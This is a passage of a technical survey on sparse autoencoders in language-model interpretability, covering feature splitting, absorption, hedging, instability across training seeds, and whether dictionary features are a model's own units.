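The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is small when few features are active or when their activations are weak. Bricken and colleagues fix the length of every decoder direction at 1. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty by lengthening the directions and shrinking the activations, without making the features sparser. Top-K SAEs, a common variant, have no sparsity penalty and instead keep only the k largest activations for each input and set the others to zero.

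The user chooses the dictionary size and sets the sparsity through λ or k. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on one layer of 512 neurons. They took no position on whether models are really made of such features or whether the features are just a convenient description. The loss has no term for human concepts or for what later layers do with x.

Researchers chose the sparse autoencoder (SAE) partly because it is a weak method. Finding the sparsest combination of features for a given vector is very hard in general, and an SAE only approximates the solution in a single step. A stronger method might recover information that the model itself can't access, since the model's own MLP layers are about as simple as an SAE.

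### Feature splitting

When researchers enlarge a dictionary, several narrower features often replace one broad feature. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, cite an example from Bricken and colleagues. A small dictionary had one feature for text in the Base64 encoding, while a larger one had three separate features for letters, digits, and Base64 that encodes ordinary text characters.

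A feature can split into far more than three features. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries of about 4,000 and 65,000 features for Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. The researchers looked for features in the large dictionary that fired mostly on tokens that activated a letter's main feature or features in the small one. With about 40 features active per token, they found a median of 579 such features per letter, which together covered 75% of the tokens.

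The model's concept in the first example could be Base64, Base64 digits or both, just as a person can know what a bird is and also what a sparrow is. Finding only the narrow features in a large dictionary doesn't show that the model lacks the broad concept. The narrow features also don't show that the model treats letters and digits differently, because SAE training favours any split that rebuilds the activations more accurately or more sparsely, whether or not later layers use the distinction. A researcher could test whether the model uses it by swapping the "digits" direction for the "letters" direction while the model runs. If its predictions stayed the same, the model would be treating the two alike, at least for those predictions.

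Splitting may do little harm if the researcher can find all the parts. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found that one dictionary for Gemma-2-2B had one feature for tokens starting with a lowercase L and another for those starting with an uppercase L. Both are easy to recognise, and a researcher who wants a detector for the letter can combine them.

### How a general feature acquires exceptions

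The sparsity penalty causes absorption, a less visible kind of splitting in which a general feature remains but doesn't fire on some of the cases it seems to cover.

Suppose the activation vector for every token that starts with s contains a unit vector **s**. The activation vector for the token "short" also contains **t**, a unit vector perpendicular to **s** that stands for that word. If we ignore everything else, the activation for "short" is **s** + **t**.

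An SAE with one feature along **s** and another along **t** can rebuild this vector exactly by setting both activations to 1, which costs a penalty of 2λ. But the second feature could instead have the direction (**s** + **t**)/√2, which also has length 1. With an activation of √2, it rebuilds the vector alone:

√2 · (**s** + **t**)/√2 = **s** + **t**

The penalty falls to 1.41λ if the "s" feature stays at zero. Both solutions rebuild "short" perfectly and incur the same penalty for every other token, so training favours the second.

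The encoder can keep the "s" feature at zero by using the vector **s** − **t**. For a token whose activation is just **s**, this gives 1. For "short", it gives

(**s** − **t**) · (**s** + **t**) = 1 − 1 = 0

The feature's decoder direction is still exactly **s**, so a researcher who examined only the direction would miss the exception. Chanin and colleagues prove a similar result in which the penalty falls from 2λ to λ. The fall is larger because their combined direction has length √2 instead of 1, but training favours absorption in both cases.

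The argument depends on a hierarchy in which **t** never occurs without **s**, because "short" always starts with s. If **t** could occur without **s**, the combined feature would wrongly add **s** to the reconstruction in those cases. Chanin and colleagues checked this with artificial activations built from four properties. When the properties occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four exactly. When one property occurred only with another, the feature for the more general property stopped firing on the joint cases. When the specific property occurred alone 5% of the time, the general feature still fired on the joint cases, but at about two thirds of its usual strength.

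Suppose that 1,000 tokens start with s and that narrower features have absorbed 200 of them. The "s" feature fires on the other 800, so its recall is 80%. Its precision may still be 100%, and all its top examples will start with s. Someone who labels the feature from those examples has no reason to suspect that it misses tokens such as "short".

### Absorption in Gemma-2-2B

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a real model, Gemma-2-2B, using first-letter spelling, a useful test because the right answer is known for every token. Each prompt listed a few words with their first letters and ended with a word whose first letter the model had to supply. The researchers trained a linear probe for each letter on the activations at that last word, then searched Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs, for the features whose encoder vectors were most similar to each probe's direction.

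In one dictionary of about 16,000 features, feature 6510 seems to detect tokens that start with s, with an F1 score of 0.81. It does not fire on "short", although a probe for the same property classifies that token correctly. Feature 1085 fires instead, as it does on other forms of the word, such as "SHORT". Feature 1085's direction is only about a fifth as similar to the probe's as feature 6510's is, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of "starts with s".

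Chanin and colleagues then set individual features to zero and measured how much the model still preferred the correct letter to the others. For "short", zeroing feature 1085 had by far the largest effect. When they removed the probe's direction from feature 1085 beforehand, zeroing the rest of it had no significant effect. This is good evidence that the model got its information about the first letter of "short" through a feature that anyone would label "short". An experimenter who zeroed only the "s" feature would have seen no change on this token and might have concluded that the model doesn't use the letter.

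"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones. Absorption was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. The paper's measure probably misses some cases, since it counts a token only if the main features for the token's first letter are completely inactive and one other feature has a much larger effect than the rest. The measure also doesn't work in the model's later layers, because by then the model has copied the first-letter information to another position.

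Zhang and colleagues used a similar measure that compares directions instead of removing features. In Top-K dictionaries of about 65,000 features with 20 to 40 active per token, they found that other features had absorbed 22–32% of the tokens that a probe classified correctly. With 160 or more active, the rate was at most 2.4% in every Top-K dictionary. In ReLU dictionaries the rate never exceeded 7.8%, but a low rate doesn't always mean that the features work well. In the sparsest ReLU dictionaries, the features that best matched a letter fired on only 9–70% of that letter's tokens, and no other feature made up for the misses.

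Allowing more active features reduces absorption but creates a different problem. The table shows averages over the 26 letters for four of the Top-K dictionaries. Each letter's "main feature" is the one most similar to that letter's probe.

| Dictionary size | Active features per token | Precision of main feature | F1 of main feature | Letters it mostly covers | Tokens on which only narrower features fire |
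|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 40 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 1.0 | 2% |
| 65,000 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.3 | 35% |
| 65,000 | 160 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 1.0 | 4% |
| 65,000 | 640 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 8.9 | 0% |

With 40 active features, the larger dictionary's main feature is more precise but misses many more of the letter's tokens. With 640, absorption disappears, but the main feature fires on at least half the tokens of almost nine letters. A paper that reports a clean feature for a concept, or a failure to find one, should therefore state the dictionary's sparsity as well as its size.

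A researcher can recover the information missing from the "s" feature by adding the "short" feature to it, but only if they know which features have absorbed the letter. That list would be long, since Zhang and colleagues found that each absorbing feature typically accounted for only about 1% of a main feature's misses. Chanin and colleagues worry most about applications such as monitoring a model for deception, where an unnoticed exception could matter a great deal.

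### Feature hedging in small dictionaries

Making the dictionary smaller reduces absorption, but Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found in *Feature Hedging* that it causes another distortion, which they call hedging. When a dictionary is too small to give a property its own feature, part of that property gets mixed into other features.

In their simplest case, an SAE has only one feature and the activations contain two properties. The general property **s** occurs in 25% of inputs, and the specific property **t** accompanies it in a fifth of these. So 20% of inputs are **s** and 5% are **s** + **t**. If the feature's direction is exactly **s**, it rebuilds the first kind perfectly and leaves a squared error of 1 on the second, an average of 0.05 × 1 = 0.050. If the direction is instead **s** plus a quarter of **t**, rescaled to length 1, the errors are about 0.06 and 0.53, and the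 average is

0.20 × 0.06 + 0.05 × 0.53 ≈ 0.038

The mixed direction gives a lower squared error on average, although it represents neither property exactly. When Chanin and colleagues trained such an SAE, its feature contained about a quarter as much of **t** as of **s**. A heavier sparsity penalty doesn't prevent this mixing, because **t** never occurs without **s**, so including some of **t** doesn't make the feature fire more often. Squared error can therefore favour mixed features too, contrary to what Bricken and colleagues had hoped.

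Hedging can occur whenever two properties are correlated, whereas absorption requires a hierarchy. If the two properties tend not to occur together, the feature includes a negative amount of the missing one. Hedging also affects the encoder and the decoder alike, while absorption changes when the general feature fires but not its direction.

To measure hedging in real models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 features to a trained dictionary and continued training. If the old features had contained parts of what the new ones represent, their directions should shift as the new features take over those parts. They compared the old features' directions with those in a copy that had the same extra training but no new features, then subtracted the shift expected along random directions. In Gemma-2-2B, hedging was much stronger in dictionaries of 4,096 features or fewer, but it was still above zero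 in the largest dictionary they tried, which had 65,536. Random directions may be too lenient a comparison, since any change during training probably follows patterns that are common in the data, so the decline with dictionary size is more convincing than the claim that hedging never reaches zero.

### Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann and colleagues designed Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, to prevent absorption. The features are in a fixed order, and training requires the first m₁ of them to rebuild the activation alone, then the first m₂, and so on up to the whole dictionary. If x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m features, the loss is

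loss = Σₘ (‖x − x̂ₘ‖² + λ Σᵢ≤ₘ fᵢ)

The outer sum runs over the chosen group sizes. Suppose the first group contains only the "s" feature, and the "short" feature belongs to the second. The first group's squared error on "short" is 1 if the "s" feature fires and 2 if it doesn't, because the group then reconstructs nothing. Not firing would reduce the penalties by 1.59λ, with λ from the first group and 0.59λ from the whole dictionary. So training favours a general feature that also fires on "short", unless λ is above about 0.63.

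However, the first group is a very small dictionary. It has to rebuild "short" without a feature for **t**, so its error falls if the "s" feature tilts towards **t**. Chanin and colleagues conclude that Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but increase hedging. They suggest giving the groups different weights in the loss to balance the two, and report that this improves the features, although neither problem disappears.

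A Matryoshka dictionary can contain both a "starts with s" feature and a "short" feature, so choosing between levels of splitting matters less. But the researcher still chooses the size of each group, which affects how general a feature must be to be included in the first group.

### What larger dictionaries add

If SAEs found a model's basic units, enlarging the dictionary would eventually stop changing the features found. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its units can't be broken down further). They tested SAEs for GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B for completeness and atomicity.

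One way to test whether a dictionary is complete is to insert features from a larger dictionary into it. If reconstruction improves, the added feature carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If reconstruction gets worse, the smaller dictionary already had similar features, and the same content is now counted twice. The similarity between decoder directions predicted reasonably well which would happen. In a GPT-2 dictionary of 1,536 features, 657 had no close counterpart in a dictionary half that size. One of them fired on the phrase "make sure", and the smaller dictionary was especially bad at reconstructing activations where this feature was active. A feature's absence from a small dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

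Other features in the larger dictionaries resembled several features from the smaller dictionaries at once. Leask and colleagues explain this with a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six features can describe a blue square by activating "blue" and "square". A dictionary of nine can have a separate feature for every combination, so only one needs to be active. As with "short", the sparsity penalty favours the combined feature, although here neither property implies the other. The penalty would produce a "blue square" feature in the larger dictionary even if the model always handled colour and shape separately.

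To break such features down, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. It had 2,304 features with which to rebuild 49,152 directions, and used about four for each. These are some of the results, with descriptions written by a language model and summarised by people:

- Albert Einstein: scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E.
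- Rugby: sports, sports leagues, Ireland, and words starting with R.
- Android: mobile phones, operating systems, and Californian cities.

The features of the meta-SAE also resembled those of an ordinary SAE of similar size. This supports the idea that larger dictionaries consist partly of recombined features from smaller ones.

The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variation in the directions, so the Einstein feature's list leaves out much of what distinguishes it from other features. For example, "a famous German scientist" also describes Max Planck. In another test, a language model was given descriptions of a feature's parts and had to pick the feature from five candidates. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance, but the four wrong candidates were random features, which are usually easy to rule out.

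The parts aren't necessarily atomic either. A meta-SAE also has a dictionary size and a sparsity penalty, so a larger one might divide "scientists" again or combine "German" with "scientist". Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task, and they don't claim to have found the true units. That is sensible for building a classifier, but whether an SAE finds a feature for Einstein still depends partly on the SAE's size.

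### Comparing features with the letters of the alphabet

Zhang and colleagues treat a concept as the set of inputs it applies to, and a feature as the set of inputs that activate it. They define three standards for a match between the two. "Detection" requires only that the feature fires on every case of the concept (100% recall), so a feature that fires on everything would pass. "Separation" also requires that the feature fires on nothing else in the data (100% precision). "Approximation" extends the comparison to activation vectors that don't occur in the data.

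These definitions also apply to groups of features, which count as active when all their members are. Suppose a model's activations for film reviews lie along a line from one star to five. A single ReLU feature fires on one side of a threshold, so it can separate the one-star reviews from the rest, but not the three-star reviews in the middle. Two features together can separate the three-star reviews if one fires above two stars and the other below four. A group of ReLU features can separate a concept exactly only if no other cases lie between cases of the concept. In artificial data, the best single feature for a concept surrounded by others had an F1 score of 0.41, and a group of seven reached 0.89. This was the best of ten training runs with different random starts. Each member of such a group may look polysemantic when examined alone.

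Zhang and colleagues also found that the best feature for a concept may be better labeled with a different concept. In a second artificial dataset, where concepts overlapped, this happened for over 80% of the concepts whose features also covered another whole concept.

They then examined 36 SAEs of Gemma-2-2B, half of them ReLU and half Top-K, with three dictionary sizes and six levels of sparsity. The inputs were 168,964 tokens made only of English letters. For each letter, they chose the most specific feature that fired on at least 70% of the tokens starting with it. They counted a match if at least 70% of the tokens activating the feature started with that letter. Only about 5% of the 936 SAE-letter pairs had a match. Choosing the feature with the highest F1 score instead also gave 5%.

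In 55% of the pairs, the feature fired on nearly all tokens starting with the letter, but fired on 2.7 times as many tokens. The feature for b, for instance, also fired on "getBean" and "listBox". Such features often fired on tokens with the letter in second position, and Zhang and colleagues describe them as detecting roughly "the letter near the start".

Even that description doesn't fit well. Claude Haiku 5.5, a language model, wrote a rule for each feature from 30 tokens that activated it and 30 that didn't. The rule for the b feature scored 0.93 on tokens not used to write it, but its F1 score on the whole vocabulary was only 0.55. The test sample contained fixed numbers of activating and non-activating tokens, so activating tokens were far more common in it than in the vocabulary. For example, a rule that accepts 95% of a feature's tokens and 9% of all others has an F1 score of 0.93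 if half the tokens activate the feature, but 0.55 if 5.6% do.

The dictionary explains only part of the mismatch. A linear probe could identify the first letter with 96% accuracy, so the activations contain it. But many of the tokens that the features missed were foreign words, and the probe did badly on these too, which suggests that the model represents their first letters weakly. The model may also use "the letter near the start" more than the first letter. Zhang and colleagues compared sets of tokens and didn't intervene on the features, so their results can't show whether it does.

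There is also reason to doubt the usual account of absorption, in which a feature for part of a concept fires in place of a feature for the whole. In one small dictionary, the main feature for s missed 682 tokens that start with s, and 306 of these activated a feature for the fragment "st". That feature also fires on "estanding", which doesn't start with s. About half of the tokens that activated absorbing features didn't start with the relevant letter. In these cases, the two features overlap but neither contains the other, and both differ from the human concept. Almost no absorbing features fired mostly on tokens that also activated the main feature, but this is partly expected, because researchers identify absorbing features by their firing where the main feature doesn't. The tokens that don't start with the letter are better evidence against a strict hierarchy.

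Some features form hierarchies that people would recognise. For example, features for Reuters and CNN fire mostly on tokens that also activate a broader feature for news media. When the broader feature was specific, firing on less than 1% of tokens, 70% of such pairs passed a test of whether the narrower concept was a kind of the broader one. But for 87% of the features that overlapped with a broader one in this way, the broader feature fired on too many tokens to count as specific, so the overlap usually doesn't show that one concept is a kind of the other.

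## Whether dictionary features are the model's own units

An SAE's features change with its dictionary size and sparsity. This would be a purely technical problem if the model computed with a definite set of units that a better SAE could find. If no such set exists, the features that researchers label are partly artifacts of the SAE.

The strong feature hypothesis holds that a model computes with a fixed set of directions, each with one meaning, so a long enough list of labelled directions would describe everything the model does. Few researchers defend the hypothesis in this form, but some of the field's ambitions depend on it. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, cite the hope that SAEs could list all of a model's features, which might let people check that the model will never lie.

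### Four premises and a regress

The hypothesis combines four premises:

- Linear: the model stores every variable it computes with as a direction.
- Atomic: these directions are the basic units of the computation, and they don't break down into others.
- Single meaning: each direction stands for one thing that a person could understand, whatever the context.
- Recoverable: an SAE trained on the model's activations finds these directions.

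Good evidence supports the weaker claim that models store many variables as directions, but it doesn't show that they store all variables this way. A direction can also represent a variable without being interpretable from the texts that activate it. For example, a model that repeats an operation three times might keep count along a direction. That direction would have a simple function, but the texts that activate it might have nothing in common that a person could name.

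One objection to the hypothesis, which doesn't depend on any experiment, is that explaining a model's abilities by its features can lead to a regress. If we say that a model recognises Arabic because it has an Arabic feature, we still have to explain what makes that feature activate on Arabic. If the answer is always another feature, the explanation never ends. For it to end, the model must at some point compute something without consulting a feature that stands for it, as Dennett argued about the chess player's rulebook. The label "Arabic text" also leaves out most of what we wanted to know, because it fits both a feature that checks for letters of the Arabic alphabet and one that is sensitive to Arabic grammar, and these require very different computations.

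Because of this regress, a list of labelled features cannot be a complete explanation. The regress is a weaker objection to a version of the claim that drops the single-meaning premise and holds only that the model's computations are operations on a fixed set of directions. In that version, the operations are the explanation, and the list of directions only provides terms for describing them.

### The case for the premises

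SAEs have found features with recognisable meanings even in very large models. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite a feature for the Byzantine Empire that Lindsey and colleagues found. It fires on "Eastern Roman Empire", on a mention of Constantinople, and on French and Spanish phrases for the empire. These texts share a subject but few words, so the feature is unlikely to be a detector for particular tokens.

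Some features also take part in computations that researchers can follow. Peng and colleagues describe a model that wrote a couplet whose lines ended in "grab it" and "rabbit". Right after the first line, features for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were both active. This suggests that the model had chosen a rhyme before it began the second line. Lindsey and colleagues, whose features came from a close relative of the SAE, supported this by intervening on them. When the model added 36 and 59, a feature for sums of roughly 40 and 50 combined with one for a final digit of 5 to give 95. These cases support the linear and single-meaning premises for particular features, but they don't show that the rest of the model works the same way.

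There is also some evidence that dictionary features have fewer meanings than the coordinates they replace. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) compared how strongly a unit responds to different classes of text, such as news about sport and news about business. If fᵢ is the distribution of the unit's activations on class i, and M is the average of the k distributions, the unit's separability is

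D = √((H(M) − average of H(fᵢ)) / log₂ k)

where H measures how spread out a distribution is. D is 0 if the unit responds identically to every class and 1 if its responses to different classes never overlap. The table gives averages for Gemma-2-2B.

| Classes | Model's own coordinates | SAE with 16,000 features | SAE with 65,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
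| News topics | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Emotions | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Encyclopedia categories | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Named entities | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

In another test, Fereidouni and colleagues took the 80 units with the highest average activation for each of four parts of speech. About 38% of these units were in all four groups in the original model, compared with 18% in the smaller SAE. So dictionary features still have overlapping meanings, but less often than the original model's units.

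This comparison has two weaknesses. Fereidouni and colleagues use "neuron" for an entry in the model's hidden state, so the result doesn't show that dictionary features are better than MLP neurons, which are the units Cammarata defends. The score also favours units that rarely fire, because any unit whose activations all fall in one class gets a perfect score, including a feature that fired only once in the test, whatever it responds to.

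### Different seeds, different features

An SAE's weights start as random numbers set by a seed. If SAEs recover units that the model already has, the choice of seed should make little difference. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with different seeds on one MLP layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both SAEs had 32,768 features and saw the same text in the same order.

A program then paired each feature in one SAE with a different feature in the other, choosing the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. It did this once with the encoder vectors and once with the decoder directions. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both. Only 42% of the features were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on the larger Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

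Many of the unshared features were hard to interpret, but some were not. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.87 out of 1 when a language model used it to pick out texts that activate the feature, yet the feature's similarity to its partner in the other SAE was only 0.10. Someone who had trained only the second SAE might never have found this feature.

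Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs. On average, about 35% of an SAE's features had no match in any of the other eight. If every feature had an independent 58% chance of lacking a match in each other SAE, only about 1.3% (0.58⁸) would have been unmatched in all eight. So some features must reappear reliably while others almost never do.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the stable features carry most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones have little effect individually and mostly respond to uncommon surface forms in the text. Together, though, they reflect low-dimensional structure that reappears between runs, so they aren't simply noise. Suppose a model stores something in a plane, and two SAEs each describe the plane with a pair of perpendicular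 axes. If one pair is turned by 60° relative to the other, the best one-to-one match gives each axis a similarity of cos 60° = 0.5. Paulo and Belrose's test would count all the axes as unshared, although both SAEs had found the same plane.

The disagreement between seeds therefore counts most directly against the recoverable premise. It also counts against the atomic premise if the model treats all axes in such a plane alike, because then neither pair of axes would be the model's own.

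Agreement between seeds also depends on the type of SAE. Paulo and Belrose found more of it for ReLU SAEs with a sparsity penalty than for Top-K SAEs, and earlier studies of small ReLU dictionaries for GPT-2 had reported over 90%. But high agreement wouldn't prove that the features are the model's own. The sparsity penalty favours absorption whatever the seed, so two SAEs could have matching features because absorption distorted both in the same way.

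### Artificial data with known features

Nobody knows the correct list of features for a real language model, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial activations with known features. They chose 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each activation vector from about 20 of them. The linear and atomic premises are true of this data by construction, so the experiment tests only whether SAEs recover the directions. The SAEs even had the right dictionary size and number of active features.

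When all the directions were equally common, a Top-K SAE recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, a variant that keeps the largest activations across a batch of inputs rather than for each input, recovered 3 of the 3,200, yet its reconstructions explained about 67% of the variance in the activations. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, the Top-K SAE recovered 43%. The other three types recovered 7–9%, mainly the most common ones, while explaining about 71% of the variance.

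An SAE can therefore rebuild activations fairly well from mostly wrong features. It is less clear how often this happens in real models. Packing 3,200 unrelated directions into 100 dimensions makes the problem hard, and a real model may store fewer features or arrange them in a way that makes them easier to find. The Top-K SAE's success also shows that the failure can be avoided, although Top-K SAEs were among the less stable in Paulo and Belrose's experiments.

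### Random models and random dictionaries

The best evidence for the single-meaning premise is that people and language models can describe so many dictionary features. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether this depends on what the model has learned. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of these models with random weights.

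A language model generated descriptions of 100 features from each SAE. It then used each description to classify whether the tokens marked in a text were the ones that activated the feature. In many settings, especially with larger models, it did about as well for the random copies as for the trained models. It did no better than chance on a control in which every occurrence of a token received a new random vector.

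A random network's features may get correct descriptions because the network receives the same vector each time a token such as "cat" appears, and some trace of that vector survives in later layers. A feature that responds to this trace does detect "cat", so its description is correct, but it describes the text and not anything the network learned. In later layers, the trained models' features responded to a wider range of tokens, while the random models' features generally responded to only one or a few. Heap and colleagues therefore accept that some features of trained models reflect learned computation, and argue only that a high average score doesn't establish this.

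Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model and randomized parts of the SAE. One version fixed the decoder directions at their random starting values. Another fixed the encoder vectors at theirs, so chance largely determined which inputs activated each feature. A "soft-frozen" version let the decoder directions change, but kept their cosine similarity with their starting values at 0.8 or more. The summary scores below are mainly from Gemma-2-2B.

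| Test | Fully trained SAE | SAE with random parts |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Quality of machine-written descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Korznikov and colleagues say that the random versions match the trained SAE. This slightly overstates their reconstruction, because the unexplained share rises from 15% to 21%. The soft-frozen version is also only partly random. Its rule allows a direction made of 0.8 parts of its random start and 0.6 parts of something learned and perpendicular to that start. Such a direction has a similarity of 0.6 with the learned part, whereas two random directions in a space of over 2,000 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When only the decoder is frozen, training can still determine when each feature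 fires, which may be enough to make the feature easy to describe.

Even so, if an SAE's score barely falls when half of the SAE is left untrained, the score is poor evidence that the trained SAE found the model's units. These experiments weaken the evidence for the "single-meaning" and "recoverable" premises, but they don't show that either is false.

The tests may also be too unreliable to settle this question. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for SAEs. He repeated each test on the same SAE with different seeds, compared scores with the truth for artificial SAEs, and checked whether scores differed reliably between stages of training. Two tests, Targeted Probe Perturbation and Spurious Correlation Removal, failed more than one of these checks, and Chanin advises against using them. The most reliable test measured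 how well a few features detect known concepts, but even it separated variants of the same type of SAE poorly. A small gain on such a test is therefore weak evidence that a new SAE comes closer to the model's own units.

### Concepts that don't fit on one direction

Days of the week repeat in a cycle, so a model might store them around a circle. If Monday is day 0, day j would have the position

(cos(2πj/7), sin(2πj/7))

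A single direction can't represent the circle of days. Along the axis through Monday, for example, Tuesday and Sunday have the same value. An SAE could cover the circle with a few directions that it reuses for every day, or it could give each day its own feature. The sparsity penalty tends to favour separate features. A researcher would then find seven features, from "Monday" to "Sunday", but none for the cycle. The order of the days would show only in the angles between the seven features' directions.

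Engels and colleagues had reported such a circle for the days of the week. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) also found curved arrangements in Llama 3.1 8B for colours, temperatures, ages and years. They call these arrangements manifolds, a mathematical term for smooth curves and surfaces, though they admit they are partly hoping that the term fits.

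They then checked how five types of SAE handle these curves. Adding features kept improving the reconstruction well beyond the number of dimensions that each curve occupies, whereas the improvement should have stopped sooner if a small group of features captured the whole curve. The SAEs had spread each curve over many partly redundant features, each covering a section of it. On the curve for calendar years, some features carried information about the decade, and others fired on years with the same last digit. A person who saw one of these features alone could describe it accurately without realising that it belonged to a larger structure.

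This counts against the strict linear premise that every variable has one direction. It also counts against the atomic premise, because position on the curve seems more basic than the sections an SAE divides it into. A defender could reply that a feature may have several dimensions, so a circle counts as one feature. This change is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis much harder to refute unless the defender says which shapes are allowed.

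Bhalla and colleagues also moved activations gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, and the model's answers changed smoothly. This is evidence that the model uses the information, but it is weaker evidence for the curve, because fading out a separate "Wednesday" direction while fading in a "Thursday" direction could have the same effect. They started with concepts that vary continuously, so their results don't show how many of a model's concepts are like this.

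Curves could explain some of the differences between SAEs trained with different seeds. There are many equally good ways to divide a circle into sections, and each seed may lead to a different one. This is consistent with Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that the subspaces are more reproducible than the features.

### When a shovel becomes a yellow shovel

If features were independent units with fixed meanings, adding a property to a description should add features without removing others, since a yellow shovel is still a shovel. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested this by adding up to five adjectives to each of 200 nouns, in prompts such as "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel", and recording which features were active on the noun.

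When adjectives were added, typically 20% to 60% of the features that had been active became inactive, and the loss grew with the number of adjectives. Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to reduce absorption, showed broadly similar losses. This suggests that absorption, such as a "yellow shovel" feature replacing a "shovel" feature, doesn't fully explain the loss. In the middle layers of one small model, about 60% of the lost features had been active in an earlier layer, so some of the information may have been available earlier and then moved or faded.

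The result counts against the single-meaning premise if the lost features stood for properties of shovels, but some probably didn't. The vector on a noun also contains information about its context, and a feature for "noun directly after an article" should switch off when "yellow" comes between the article and the noun. These models process text from left to right, so in "This is a shovel that is yellow", the last three words can't affect the vector on "shovel". The noun would lose no features, although the phrase means the same as "a yellow shovel". The losses therefore measure both how context changes a vector and how the model combines concepts. Top-K SAEs can't pass such a test in any case, because a new feature can become active only if another switches off.

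Bolik and colleagues also tested whether the overlap between sets of active features matches people's judgements of how typical something is of its category. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, so the features active on "robin" and "bird" should overlap more than those active on "penguin" and "bird". For most categories, the correlation between overlap and people's rankings was close to zero. The model's own vectors also reflect typicality poorly, so the SAE may be representing the model accurately. The result is a reason not to equate the features with human concepts, but it doesn't show that they aren't the model's units.

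### Useful without being the model's own

Paulo and Belrose conclude that researchers should treat an SAE's features as a useful way of dividing up activation space, not as a complete list of what the model uses. If a model handles colour and shape separately, features such as "blue square" still let a researcher test one combination at a time instead of every picture, provided the model behaves consistently within each combination. But those features would be a poor guide to what the model does with a new combination, whereas knowing that it handles colour and shape separately would help. So whether the features are good enough depends on whether the researcher wants to describe familiar cases or predict new ones.

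Peng and colleagues make a more specific case for SAEs, arguing that they are better for discovering unknown concepts than for acting on known ones. They call a concept unknown if the researcher couldn't have named it in advance as the answer, even if it is an ordinary idea such as surprise.

They use this distinction to explain some disappointing results. Kantamneni and colleagues compared classifiers on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers using an SAE's features did no better than those using the model's activations directly, even when training examples were scarce or some were mislabelled. Peng and colleagues point out that the features are computed from the activations and so can't contain more information. SAEs also did worse than simpler methods at steering a model towards a chosen concept.

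Discovery is different because the researcher does not yet have a concept for a classifier to detect. To find out what makes people click on news headlines, Movva and colleagues trained an SAE on vectors that represent texts, selected the features that best predicted engagement, and had a language model describe them. This produced a larger number of statistically significant hypotheses than the alternatives they tried. A researcher can then label headlines for the suggested concept and test the hypothesis without the SAE, so a feature that misses some examples of the concept does limited harm.

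This defence is more secure than the strong feature hypothesis because it needs none of the four premises. However, the final check is easier for claims about headlines than for claims about a model. Labelling texts can show that surprise predicts clicks, but showing that a model uses surprise requires intervening on the model, as in the "rabbit" example.

Checking a discovery also can't reveal what the SAE missed. Many interpretable features appear with one seed and not another, so a researcher auditing a model for unknown problems should train several SAEs. Even if a concept is absent from all of them, the researcher shouldn't treat that as proof that the model lacks it. Peng and colleagues acknowledge another view, that the most important problems involve known concepts. Someone who wants to detect deception already knows what to look for, and may do better with a probe.

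## Reading neurons and directions as words

A researcher can also label a unit by the words it makes a language model more likely to produce. The researcher doesn't need to collect texts that activate the unit, because the model's output matrix converts any internal vector into scores for tokens. These labels are easy to read, but a token can be part of a word, a word with two meanings, or just the closest available name for something else.

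### One score for every token

The output matrix has one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. In a vocabulary projection, token i's score is the dot product of its row uᵢ with the vector h. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

sᵢ = uᵢ · h

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Models usually normalise h first, which the examples below ignore. When we compare two tokens, the sum cancels:

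ln(pᵢ / pⱼ) = sᵢ − sⱼ

So only differences between scores matter, and adding the same amount to every score changes nothing.

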